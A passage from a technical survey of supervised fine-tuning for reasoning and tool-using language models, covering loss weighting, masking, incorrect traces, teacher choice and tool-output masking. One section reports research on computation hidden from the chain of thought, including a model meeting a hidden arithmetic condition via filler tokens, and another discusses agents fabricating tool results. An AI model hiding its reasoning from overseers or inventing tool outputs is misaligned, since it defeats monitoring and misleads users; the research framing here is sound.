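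Two projects from early 2025 used far less data. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues selected 1,000 problems from a pool of 59,000, with traces from a Google reasoning model, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The resulting model scored 50.0 percent on AIME 2024. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3 percent, and training on a random 1,000 examples gave 36.7 percent. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap between the selected and random examples is four problems. For LIMO, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on 817 examples and reported 57.1 percent. They argued that a model with enough knowledge from pre-training needs only a few good demonstrations, which is the superficial alignment hypothesis applied to reasoning.

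Some newer methods, described in Yu and colleagues' survey of reasoning SFT, combine the two sources. They keep the student's correct attempts and, where it fails, have it rewrite a solution while it can see a reference answer. The rewritten trace is closer to what the student would produce on its own, so training on it disturbs the student's other abilities less.

### A long trace and a short answer

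If a trace has 2,000 tokens and the answer has 20, the answer makes up about 1 percent of the tokens counted in the loss. Its share of the loss is usually even smaller, because the answer often already appears near the end of the trace, which makes it easier to predict. If the average loss is 0.3 per trace token and 0.05 per answer token, the answer contributes 1 of a summed loss of 601, or 0.17 percent.

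The answer's small share of the loss isn't necessarily a fault. It is small partly because copying a conclusion from the trace is easy, and tokens that the model already predicts well need little training. But the imbalance causes two problems. If the model starts giving wrong answers after sound reasoning, the loss curve will hardly change. And the closing tag, which the model must produce before the user can get an answer, is only one token among 2,000. At every other position in the trace, the model learns to continue.

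The simplest remedy is to average the trace and the answer separately and then combine the two means:

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\, \bar{\ell}_{\text{trace}} + \lambda\, \bar{\ell}_{\text{answer}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the trace and the answer each get half the weight, whatever their lengths. In the example, an answer token then has 100 times the weight of a trace token.

Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, used this loss to train models that sort financial headlines into 35 classes. Each response was a long trace followed by a single label. They report that training with all tokens weighted equally was unstable and that the student didn't reliably learn to classify. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.99 and found 0.5 the most stable, but give no table of results. Their task is also an extreme case, since most of a response's usefulness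 lies in a few tokens.

The same study gives a reason to keep at least some of the loss on the trace. The researchers removed half of a 32-billion-parameter model's parameters, which cut its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 83.6 to 40.3. Training the smaller model on traces and labels recovered part of the drop, although every example was about financial headlines. Training it on labels alone, with the same kind of loss, lowered the score further as the dataset grew.

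*Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (Ghita and Desai, 2026) later adopted equal weights for general chat data. It relies on the earlier study for evidence of the benefit and doesn't compare the loss with plain averaging. Both studies mostly trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens instead of a single correct token. The later study often used only the most likely tokens. Because of this training method, the results of both studies may not carry over exactly to ordinary SFT.

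### Changing the weights during training

In *Balanced Thinking*, Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026) tested a method called SCALe, which also averages the loss over the trace and the answer separately but changes their weights during training. The answer keeps a weight of 1 while the trace's weight falls smoothly from 1 to 0.5, so the answer's share of the total rises from a half to two thirds. This schedule is meant to teach the form of reasoning first and accuracy later. They fine-tuned three models that accept images and text on a dataset in which traces are on average about 150 times as long as answers. The table gives accuracy and the percentage of outputs that never reach an answer.

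| Model and test | Accuracy, standard loss | Accuracy, SCALe | No answer, standard loss | No answer, SCALe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, ScienceQA | 80.2 | 82.6 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA 7B, IconQA | 67.5 | 68.3 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, ScienceQA | 85.8 | 85.9 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, IconQA | 64.8 | 65.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, ScienceQA | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, IconQA | 71.4 | 71.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

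All six accuracies rose, but only one rose by more than about a point. ScienceQA has 2,017 test questions, so sampling error is close to one point. With Qwen2.5-VL, fixed equal weights gave about a third of the small gain (85.2 and 71.6), and the falling weight gave the rest.

Much of the improvement may come from models reaching an answer more often. In three of the six rows, the drop in missing answers is larger than the rise in accuracy, and in the first row it equals most of the rise. SCALe counts the closing tag as part of the answer, which greatly raises that token's weight. Ghita and Desai count it as part of the trace, where it has the same weight as any other trace token. Nobody has yet tested moving the tag alone, which would be an easy first experiment for anyone whose model reasons without stopping.

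After a later stage of reinforcement learning, models that started from SCALe still scored 0.7 to 3.5 points higher than those that started from standard SFT. Fixed equal weights did not have this effect, and for Qwen2.5-VL they led to slightly lower final scores than the standard loss did (84.2 against 85.1 on ScienceQA).

Plain averaging is still a sensible default when answers follow directly from the trace, as in mathematics. Separate means are worth testing if the answer is a label or a long piece of writing for which the trace is only a plan, or if more than a percent or two of outputs end without an answer. Developers should measure that percentage separately, because an accuracy score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from missing ones.

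### Masking the first attempt

Traces that contain an error and its later correction are useful for teaching a model to correct errors, but the standard loss also trains the model to make the error. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) divide each response into a first answer, a critique and, where needed, a revision. If the first answer is wrong, they mask it from the loss but keep it in the context for the critique and revision, which both count toward the loss. A bad early answer in a conversation can be masked in the same way.

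The researchers also used the end token to teach the model when to stop. If the first answer was right, the end token follows the critique. Otherwise, a revision does. They wanted to discourage pointless checking because, in the reasoning models they examined, over 90 percent of revisions did not change whether the answer was correct.

In a test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, counting the wrong first answers in the loss lowered scores on every benchmark shown. The paper plots this result without printing the numbers. The SFT stage as a whole had mixed effects on the average over eight tests:

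| Model | Before training | After structured SFT | After RL as well | Ordinary traces, SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.6 | 39.2 | 48.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.1 | 26.5 | 39.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.7 | 29.2 | 34.3 | 33.4 |

Both Qwen models got worse after SFT. The smaller one fell from 69 to 30 percent on a set of school science questions, although its training data was all mathematics. SFT did improve the models' judgement of their own answers, with accuracy rising from 56 to 72 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning then raised the lost scores above their original levels. The final lead over ordinary traces is about one point, and it includes the effect of specially designed rewards, so the mask can explain only part of it.

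### Masking the answer

Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, reversed the usual order. Their models answer first and justify the answer afterwards. A program can stop the output as soon as the answer is complete, so the user doesn't have to wait or pay for any reasoning. For training, the researchers used justifications written by the model itself, masked the answer $y$ and counted only the justification $c$:

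$$L = -\sum_i \log p(c_i \mid x, y, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

They tuned ten open models in this way and report higher accuracy in 91 percent of the combinations of model and test. The average relative gain was 44 percent on AMC, a set of school mathematics contests, 13 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 3 percent on GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems. The large relative gains start from low scores, because these models were answering hard problems without writing out their working. On the hardest AMC contest, the models scored between 4 and 20 percent before training. A relative gain of 44 percent would raise a score of 8 percent by less than four percentage points.

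The result seems odd because the loss never rewards a correct answer and the causal mask stops the answer from depending on the text after it. Any benefit must come from changes to the weights or from the instruction in the prompt. Telling a model to answer first and then justify the answer, with no training, raised accuracy in 85 percent of cases. Training beat the instruction alone in 73 percent of cases.

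Two mechanisms could explain the extra gain. The gradient from the justification passes through the internal vectors at the answer's positions, so it can change how the model processes a question before answering. Justifications also give the model more text about the domain to train on, as prompts do when they are included in the loss, which sometimes helps. Sin and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that masking the answer prevents the model from overfitting to it.

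### Do the traces have to be right?

Most developers discard traces that end in a wrong answer. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. They drew 3,000 problems from a collection of mathematics questions and had Qwen3-4B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, write 16 solutions to each. A checking program found 22,222 solutions correct and 25,778 incorrect. The researchers then fine-tuned four models separately on each set, for three passes over the data.

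The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. The first three score columns show the percentage of single attempts that succeeded. The last three show pass@16, the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model | Before | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Before, pass@16 | Correct, pass@16 | Incorrect, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 50.5 | 57.5 | 56.1 |
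| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 62.8 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 56.3 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 49.3 | 60.7 | 59.8 |

Overall, training on incorrect traces produced 94.7 percent of the gain in mathematics that correct traces did. Llama reached only 79 percent with the standard loss, while Qwen3-4B did slightly better when trained on incorrect traces than on correct ones. On tests of general knowledge, science and coding, the two kinds of trace gave averages within two points of each other. The pattern held with a different teacher, Gemma 3 12B, and with longer traces that Qwen3-4B generated in its reasoning mode.

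An example shows how wrong solutions can be such good training material. The problem is to compute the product $\frac{8}{4} \cdot \frac{12}{8} \cdot \frac{16}{12} \cdots \frac{2008}{2004}$. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves 502. The incorrect trace uses the right pattern and writes out and cancels the terms properly, but it starts counting from 2 instead of 1 and arrives at 503/2. All but a few of its tokens would also fit in a correct solution.

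The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The incorrect set is 16 percent larger and contains more solutions to hard problems, because problems the teacher always solved contribute nothing to it. Both differences could improve the results of training on incorrect traces. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their teacher was competent, so many of the wrong solutions were nearly right. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about traces that ramble, contradict themselves or use a hopeless method.

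It is also consistent with the earlier point that NLL training copies mistakes that recur in its data. The mistakes in long solutions vary, and no single one recurs often enough for the model to learn it. After training on wrong solutions, Qwen3-4B solved 34.6 percent of the same problems, up from about 13 percent before training, whereas memorising those solutions would have lowered its accuracy.

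### Few problems and easy problems

Yu and colleagues also varied the number of problems while keeping the total number of sampled solutions the same. They went from 500 problems with 128 solutions each to 16,000 problems with four each, and this time kept only the correct solutions. Average accuracy was almost the same across this range for all four models.

In another test, they used only problems that the student model could already solve. They gave two larger base models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, eight attempts at each problem and kept the problems each model solved at least seven times, which left 444 problems for one model and 643 for the other. Training on many solutions to these problems improved scores on the mathematics tests about as much as training on 3,000 random problems, so the gains can hardly have come from learning new answers.

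The researchers use these results to propose the behavioural hypothesis that distillation mainly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step work. Perhaps their strongest evidence is an experiment in the appendix, where Qwen3-4B-Base scored 44.6 percent on the mathematics tests after training on solutions to science questions and 42.8 percent after training on mathematics.

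Incorrect traces are useful when correct ones are scarce. With only 512 correct traces, adding five incorrect ones for each correct one raised the smallest model's average from 20.4 to 26.4 percent. Part of that gain could come from the larger number of updates, since every run made 15 passes over its data. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. The mask used by Han and colleagues is still useful when a correction follows a mistake, because masking the mistake leaves plenty to train on.

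### Whether students solve new problems

Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded in 6.9 percent of single attempts but solved half the problems at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16). Fine-tuning on correct traces raised the single-attempt rate by 19.6 points and pass@16 by 7.0. Most of the single-attempt gain could come from the model more consistently producing solutions it already found occasionally.

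But pass@16 rose by 7 to 12 points for every model, so fine-tuning did more than concentrate probability on problems the models already solved within 16 tries. The models may still have been able to solve the extra problems before training, but only rarely. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, its pass@16 is 0.15, and raising its success rate to one in ten brings pass@16 to 0.81. Distinguishing new abilities from rare ones would take hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, the hardest of the five tests, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 30 percent on pass@16 both before training and after training on correct traces. A later section compares SFT with reinforcement learning in this respect.

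### The choice of teacher

The choice of teacher matters, even if the correctness and variety of the traces matter little. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) found this in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*. They collected about 500,000 mathematics problems and obtained a correct solution to each from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They then fine-tuned four students on each set with identical settings and averaged each student's scores over five tests.

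| Student | DeepSeek-R1 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

Students trained on gpt-oss traces outperformed those trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces every time, even though their training loss was higher, at about 0.6 compared with 0.2 to 0.3. Tripling the training steps didn't close the performance gap. DeepSeek-R1's traces are longer, so its students might have run out of tokens during the tests, but raising the limit from 32,000 to 96,000 didn't close the gap either.

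Li and colleagues examined the loss on individual tokens and attributed the difference to DeepSeek-R1's traces having more easy tokens between the hard ones. After training on these traces, about three quarters of the tokens had a loss below 0.1, mostly routine steps within a calculation. The loss was high on words that start a new line of thought, such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Thus", but the average loss on these words was similar in both datasets (1.5 and 1.8 after training).

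This dilution can produce the whole difference. Suppose the tokens that start a new step have a loss of 1.6 and all others have a loss of 0.05. The mean loss is about 0.2 if one token in ten starts a new step, and about 0.57 if one in three does. The student predicts the important tokens equally well either way, so the lower mean is not evidence that it reasons better. Some methods in the survey by Yu and colleagues select the teacher responses that the student finds most probable. That rule would probably have chosen the worse teacher here.

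The traces also differed in structure. The gpt-oss traces tended to follow one line of deduction to its end. The DeepSeek-R1 traces often started a new idea before finishing the last, and students trained on them did the same. To test this explanation, the researchers deleted random steps from the traces and trained again. Students trained on gpt-oss traces got much worse, while those trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces lost little and sometimes improved, which suggests that many of the steps deleted from the DeepSeek-R1 traces were redundant. The average score rose by up to 3.6 points when the researchers removed the DeepSeek-R1 traces that changed direction most often.

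These findings fit the behavioural hypothesis better than they first appear to. A student model copies how its teacher reasons, so detours that don't harm the teacher's performance can still harm the student's. Filtering out traces that wander may therefore help more than adding another correctness filter.

The best teacher also depends on the student. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write solutions in both of its modes. The longer traces from its reasoning mode raised the 4-billion-parameter student's average from 42.8 to 46.5 percent, but lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter student's from 26.5 to 20.9. Their survey cites a study that found that accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer, and that the best length is greater for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models. The finding about more capable models seems at odds with the Qwen3 results, where the stronger student benefited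 from longer traces. Training on a few thousand traces from each candidate teacher and comparing the students is safer than relying on any of these rules.

The effect of the loss function also depends on trace length. A popular alternative to NLL improved results on short traces but worsened them on very long ones.

### What the trace leaves out

SFT can copy only the reasoning that a teacher writes down. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, studied computation that leaves no readable record. They asked 13 recent models to answer questions without writing out any working, but placed filler, such as a list of animals or the digits of pi, before the answer. The filler was identical for every question, so it contained no information about any of them. The tasks were four-digit multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the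 variables in code. Many models did better with the filler, by up to 13 percentage points.

Filler tokens probably help because even a meaningless token gives the model another position at which to compute, and later positions can use the result. That isn't the whole explanation, because in one multiplication test filler still helped when the researchers stopped the filler positions from reading the question. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition on its answers without losing accuracy on the main task.

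Baherwani and colleagues then tried to train this ability into a model. Supervised fine-tuning did not transfer the benefit. Reinforcement learning made Qwen3-235B much more likely to write some fillers than others, but did not lastingly improve its accuracy.

SFT may fail because a fixed sequence of filler is very easy to predict, so the loss on its tokens soon falls to near zero and stops affecting the weights. The model can then learn to do useful computation at the filler positions only through gradients from the answer's loss, which don't specify what that computation should be. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pfau and colleagues in which models trained specifically with filler did learn to use it on tasks that can be split into parallel parts. But a student that reproduces a teacher's text perfectly may still not perform the computations the teacher performed while writing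 it.

A trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Training with NLL makes the student's text resemble the example traces, but it doesn't test whether the student's answer depends on the steps it writes. The training data may also be misleading. With STaR's hints, the model was given the answer before it wrote the reasoning, yet the finished example presents that reasoning as the way to the answer. A justification in the style of Post-Reasoning comes after the answer, so it can't have caused it. Baherwani and colleagues also cite work by Boppana and colleagues showing that a model's final answer can sometimes be read from its internal vectors long before the trace appears to reach it.

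The models here do much better on hard mathematics when they write out their work. But a trace that helps a model reach an answer can still omit part of the computation or include steps that made no difference, so reading it can't settle which steps mattered. A more direct test is to change a step, let the model continue from there and see whether the answer changes. If changing a number that the answer supposedly depends on leaves the answer the same, the model probably reached it some other way, though it may instead have corrected the error without writing the correction down.

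## Training on tool calls and their results

Unlike reasoning traces, which contain only the model's own text, training examples with tool calls also include the output of tools such as a search engine or a terminal. Most developers leave this output out of the loss. Experiments from 2026 suggest that including it makes little difference right after SFT but can help if the model is then trained with RL.

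### A tool call as a token sequence

Suppose a user asks whether to take a coat in Lima, and the model can look up the weather. The token counts below are invented, and the table omits the role markers that the chat template adds.

| Part | Content | Written by | Tokens | Loss mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | A function, `get_weather`, that takes a city | Developer | 60 | 0 |
| Request | The question about the coat | User | 12 | 0 |
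| Reasoning | A note that the answer depends on today's weather | Model | 15 | 1 |
| Call | `{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Lima"}}` and an end token | Model | 21 | 1 |
| Result | 17 degrees, cloudy, a station number and a time | Weather program | 40 | 0 |
| Answer | Advice to take a light coat, and an end token | Model | 15 | 1 |

Only 51 of the 163 tokens count in the loss. The call has a fixed structure so that a program can read it. This one is in JSON, a common data format, but some models use XML-like tags. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) warns that the server must parse the same format the training data uses, or the model will write sensible calls that never run.

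When the model is in use, it writes its reasoning and the call, and the end token stops generation. A program then reads the function's name and arguments, runs the function, and appends a marker for tool output followed by the real result. The model resumes with the result in its context and either makes another call or answers. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop for terminal tasks. Its program runs the first command it finds and returns the terminal's output and exit code, plus a warning if the model broke the format. A task can take up to 16 rounds.

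The training loss has to include the end token after a tool call, just like the one after an answer. Otherwise the model may keep writing where the tool's result should go.

### Toolformer's filter

In 2023 Schick and colleagues at Meta created Toolformer using only a few human examples of tool use in a prompt. They had the GPT-J model insert possible calls to tools such as a calculator and a search engine into ordinary web text. They then ran the calls and kept only those whose results made the following text easier to predict.

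Let $L(z)$ be the weighted NLL of the next few tokens when the model has also read $z$. The weights fall from one third on the first token to zero after the fifth. For a call $c$ with result $r$, the rule was to keep the call if

$$\min\{L(\varnothing),\, L(c)\} - L(c, r) \geq \tau,$$

where $\varnothing$ means no call and $\tau$ is a fixed margin. The comparison includes $L(c)$, the loss with the call but no result, because the wording of a call can itself give away what comes next.

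For example, suppose a text contains "12 crates of 35 bottles make 420 bottles", and the model gives "420" a probability of 0.05 without a calculator call, 0.04 with the call but no result, and 0.90 with the call and its result. The token's loss falls from 3.00 without the call to 0.11 with the result. If the other tokens' losses stay the same, the weighted loss falls by a third of that difference, or 0.96, so the call passes a margin of 0.5.

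The team then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the calls that passed the filter, using an ordinary language-modelling loss that did not mask the results. The resulting model, Toolformer, scored 40.4 percent on ASDiv, a set of school arithmetic problems, while the much larger GPT-3 scored 14.0 percent. But the filter tested each call separately, by its effect on predicting the next few words, so it could not select a series of calls that becomes useful only at the end.

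### What counts today

Developers now usually train on whole tasks and select them by outcome. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep a task only if a check of the outcome, such as the final state of a database, confirms success. Their 30,395 examples average about 13,000 tokens and six tool calls. They compute the loss on what the model writes and mask out the tool outputs, which stay in the context.

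SFT on this data raised the score of Qwen3-Coder-30B from 52.4 to 85.1 on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, and from 16.9 to 52.8 on MCP-Atlas, which covers a wide range of tools. The same model fine-tuned on Toucan-1.5M, a much larger public collection, scored 77.7 on τ²-bench and 22.5 on MCP-Atlas. Yuan and colleagues did not vary the mask, so these results show the value of good examples but not whether masking the outputs helped.

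This mask can be wrong without any warning. Qwen3.5's chat template lacks the keywords that the TRL library uses to find the assistant's text. Verma reports that turning on `assistant_only_loss` then either raises an error or produces a mask of zeros, so no tokens count toward the loss. Before training, a script should check that the loss includes some tokens, covers every tool call and excludes all tool results.

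Some developers also give calls extra weight. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library that uses a weight of 1 for reasoning and answers, 2 for calls and 0 for results. Calls get the most weight because one missing bracket can stop a tool from running, whereas imprecise prose still informs the user.

In the coat example, doubling the call's weight raises its share of the total weight from 41 to 58 percent. The brackets may get little of the extra push, because doubling the push adds only 0.01 for a bracket with a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.60 for a city name with a probability of 0.40. Once the model knows the syntax, double weight therefore mostly strengthens the choice of function and arguments. This is useful when only one choice is right, but less useful when several searches would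 have worked equally well.

In AgentTune's masks, "true" marks a message to leave out of the loss, whereas in TRL's completion mask it marks a token to include. Converting one mask to the other without inverting the values would train the model on only the text that should have been left out.

### The case for masking results

Verma argues that a model trained to predict tool outputs learns to invent them. It might write a plausible temperature instead of calling the weather service. A web agent might make up a page's contents or a confirmation that an order went through. This problem would not show up in the training loss, which falls smoothly as the model gets better at predicting results.

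Masking the result also limits the loss to text that the model has to produce. If the result counted in the coat example, it would make up 40 of the 91 counted tokens, or 44 percent. Some of those tokens, such as the station number, can't be predicted from anything earlier in the sequence, but NLL would still produce large gradients for them.

However, learning to predict what a command will print might help a model choose commands, because the model has to represent what the command does. Predicting the outputs needs no new data and hardly any extra computation, because the model already processes them as context.

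### Counting terminal output

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested this argument on 50,000 examples of the DeepSeek-V3.2 model working in a terminal. About 45 percent of the tokens were terminal output. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B once with the outputs masked and once with them counted. If $A$ is the set of tokens the model writes and $O$ the set of output tokens, the loss was

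$$L_\lambda = \frac{\sum_{t \in A} \ell_t + \lambda \sum_{t \in O} \ell_t}{|A| + \lambda |O|}.$$

The output weight $\lambda$ works like the prompt weight described earlier. It was 0 when outputs were masked and 1 when they counted toward the loss. The user's task stayed masked in both cases.

All the models then went through the same RL on 2,392 other terminal tasks, using GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at each task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. This stage applied no loss to outputs. The table gives results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, with 16 attempts at each.

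| Model and stage | pass@1, masked | pass@1, counted | pass@16, masked | pass@16, counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B after SFT | 4.5 ± 0.4 | 4.4 ± 0.4 | 16.9 ± 1.2 | 18.0 ± 1.4 |
| 4B after RL | 5.6 ± 0.4 | 7.2 ± 0.4 | 18.0 ± 1.4 | 19.1 ± 1.4 |
| 8B after SFT | 9.2 ± 0.5 | 7.9 ± 0.5 | 24.7 ± 1.2 | 22.5 ± 1.2 |
| 8B after RL | 12.3 ± 0.5 | 11.0 ± 0.5 | 23.6 ± 1.2 | 27.0 ± 1.3 |

After SFT, counting tool outputs in the loss made no difference to the smaller model and slightly lowered the larger model's scores. After RL, the smaller model did better with them counted. The larger model did worse on single attempts but solved more tasks when it had 16 tries.

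The ± figures are one standard error, calculated by resampling the attempts at each task. They do not include variation between tasks or between training runs. Even so, of the three main differences after RL, only the gap at 4B clearly exceeds them, at nearly three standard errors of the difference. The two gaps at 8B are just under two. At pass@16, the model trained on outputs solved 24 tasks (27.0 percent) and the other model solved 21 (23.6 percent). Five of the 24 were tasks the other model missed, and the other model solved two that the model trained on outputs did not.

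The clearest gain was on a different kind of problem, a set of 225 code-editing tasks. After RL, the 4B model trained with outputs counted in the loss scored 13.9 ± 0.7 percent on single attempts, compared with 9.7 ± 0.6 percent for the model trained with outputs masked. Before RL, it had scored slightly lower than the masked model, at 1.0 percent compared with 1.4. At 8B, the scores after RL were 14.2 and 12.7 percent, a gap of little more than one standard error.

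The team also varied the output weight for the 8B model. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1, pass@8 after RL rose from 21.0 to 21.3, 22.5 and 23.6. Pass@1 fell from 12.3 to 11.4 and then 11.0, where it stayed. Each change is within the error bars, but the order is consistent with a trade-off between solving tasks reliably in one attempt and solving a wider range of tasks over eight.

### Why the difference appears only after RL

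Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients. At several points during SFT, they used the same 256 held-out examples to compute one gradient from the tokens the model writes, $g_A$, and another from the tool outputs, $g_O$. The cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated, started at 0.83 and fell to about zero within 10 to 20 updates.

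A small update of size $\eta$ against $g_A$ changes the loss on outputs by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_O = -\eta\, \|g_A\|\, \|g_O\| \cos(g_A, g_O).$$

At the start of training, learning to write commands also improves the prediction of their outputs, but this stops once the cosine reaches zero. When outputs were masked from the loss, the model went on to fit the commands while its prediction of outputs became worse than the base model's. By the end, its output gradient was about 41 times as large as its command gradient. When outputs were counted in the loss, this ratio stayed near 0.5.

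The same formula applies in the other direction, so learning to predict outputs has little immediate effect on the loss for commands. This is consistent with the similar scores after SFT, but it does not explain why better prediction of outputs should help during RL.

The researchers attribute this to the variety of the model's attempts. After RL, the 8B model with counted outputs was less certain about the later parts of its commands, such as file paths and settings. In one task, it had to start a virtual machine that needed more memory than the default. A successful attempt tried 128, 512 and then 1,024 megabytes. The model trained with masked outputs failed this task all 16 times. Sampling the masked model's tokens more randomly, until its uncertainty matched the other model's, solved no additional tasks, so randomness alone does not explain the gap.

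A simpler explanation is possible. When outputs count toward the loss, each command token has only about half the weight it would otherwise have, so the model may fit the teacher's commands less tightly and keep more alternatives open for RL. The team could have tested this by running RL on a masked model trained with fewer or smaller SFT updates, but did not. One of their controls also raises doubts about what the 8B model learns from the outputs. After SFT, a model trained with unrelated log files in place of the real outputs had the same pass@1, 7.9 percent.

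Other control experiments support training on commands and outputs together. Training for one pass on outputs alone and then one on commands alone gave no advantage after RL. A model trained only on outputs solved no tasks.

### How far stopping the model helps

A model could invent a tool result after making a call or instead of making one. Stopping generation at the end of each call prevents the first, whatever the model has learned about tool results, because the program inserts the real result before the model can write its own. The chat template also helps, because in training every result follows a marker for tool output, which the model never has to write.

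This protection depends on the model ending its turn properly and on the program stopping generation there. If the end token is left out of the loss, or if the server ignores it, a model trained on tool outputs can easily continue by writing a convincing fake result.

Stopping doesn't help in the second case, where the model makes no call and states in its answer that Lima is at 17 degrees. Masking doesn't prevent this either, because the masked example still trains the model to write an answer containing a temperature, which is correct only because it comes from the result in the context.

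The terminal experiment gives some evidence that including terminal outputs in the SFT loss doesn't train a model to make them up. Including them lowered success rates little or not at all, and an agent that made up outputs would fail many tasks, since a program checks whether each task succeeded. But success rates don't measure how often a model states something that no result supports. A direct test is to return an unlikely value, such as 41 degrees for Lima, or an error. If the model answers 17 degrees in either case, it isn't using the result.

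Masking tool outputs in the loss is safer if developers will release the model straight after SFT. Including them is worth trying if RL follows and the finished system can make several attempts, for instance when tests can identify a working program. Even then, passwords and private data in the outputs should stay masked.

### Predicting outputs during RL

The same idea can also apply in the RL stage. Shrivastava and colleagues add a loss on terminal outputs to GRPO:

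$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{output}}.$$

They chose this approach because RL wastes most of its attempts. With Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15 percent of attempts solve the task, and when every attempt in a group fails, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. But each failed attempt still records the terminal's output after every command.

In RL, weights between 0.01 and 0.05 worked. At 0.1, performance levelled off or got worse. At 0.2, training could collapse, with the model issuing commands whose outputs were easy to predict but useless. SFT does not carry this risk because the commands in its data are fixed, whereas in RL the model's own behaviour determines what it has to predict. The safe range for the RL weight is narrow, though the weight is not directly comparable with the weight of 1 in SFT because it multiplies a different kind of loss.

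The loss also excluded the program's warnings about badly formatted commands. The model memorised these within about 60 updates and learned nothing more from them after that.

The table gives single-attempt success on 100 held-out tasks like those in training and on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The runs used a weight of 0.05.

| Starting model | Held-out, RL alone | Held-out, with outputs | Terminal-Bench, RL alone | Terminal-Bench, with outputs |
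|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 63.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT on terminal tasks | 63.5 | 73.1 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 | 65.0 | 5.2 | 10.8 |

Shrivastava and colleagues report that Terminal-Bench scores roughly doubled for the two models without terminal SFT. The standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so the gain for Qwen3-8B could be due to chance, but the gain for Qwen3-14B probably is not. The model already trained with SFT on about 15,000 terminal demonstrations gained almost nothing on this test.

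Zhang and colleagues also tried the method after SFT, with similarly weak results. For the 8B model trained with masked outputs, predicting outputs during RL lowered pass@1 from 12.3 to 9.6 and raised pass@16 from 23.6 to 25.8. A model may already learn from demonstrations much of what it can learn from terminal output. If so, the extra loss is most useful when demonstrations are scarce.

NLL may not be the best loss for outputs. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that unpredictable tokens, such as product names and random strings, contributed a disproportionate share of the NLL gradient. They used a loss of $1 - p$ instead, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. The gradient on that token's logit then has size $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.99 under NLL. Their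 method also reduces the weight on outputs as the model earns more reward. With these changes and a filter that selects steps where the model was unsure what to do, Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 70.0 to 77.9 percent.

### Using results without predicting them

Su, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACC* that when tool outputs are masked, the model gets little practice at combining them. In a task with ten calls like the one in the coat example, the final answer would make up only 4 percent of the counted tokens. The rest would train the model to choose its next step, which often depends only on the latest result.

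The paper's argument from the small share of the loss is stronger than its other argument, that the gradient from the final answer reaches an early result only through all the turns in between. In a standard transformer, the answer can attend directly to any earlier token, and the gradient can return the same way.

The researchers propose to fix this by rearranging finished tasks. They gather the documents, files or tables that an agent used into one long text, sometimes add irrelevant ones, and shuffle them. The model then has to answer the original question from this text without tools. The results are still masked, but the loss now counts only the tokens in the final reasoning and answer.

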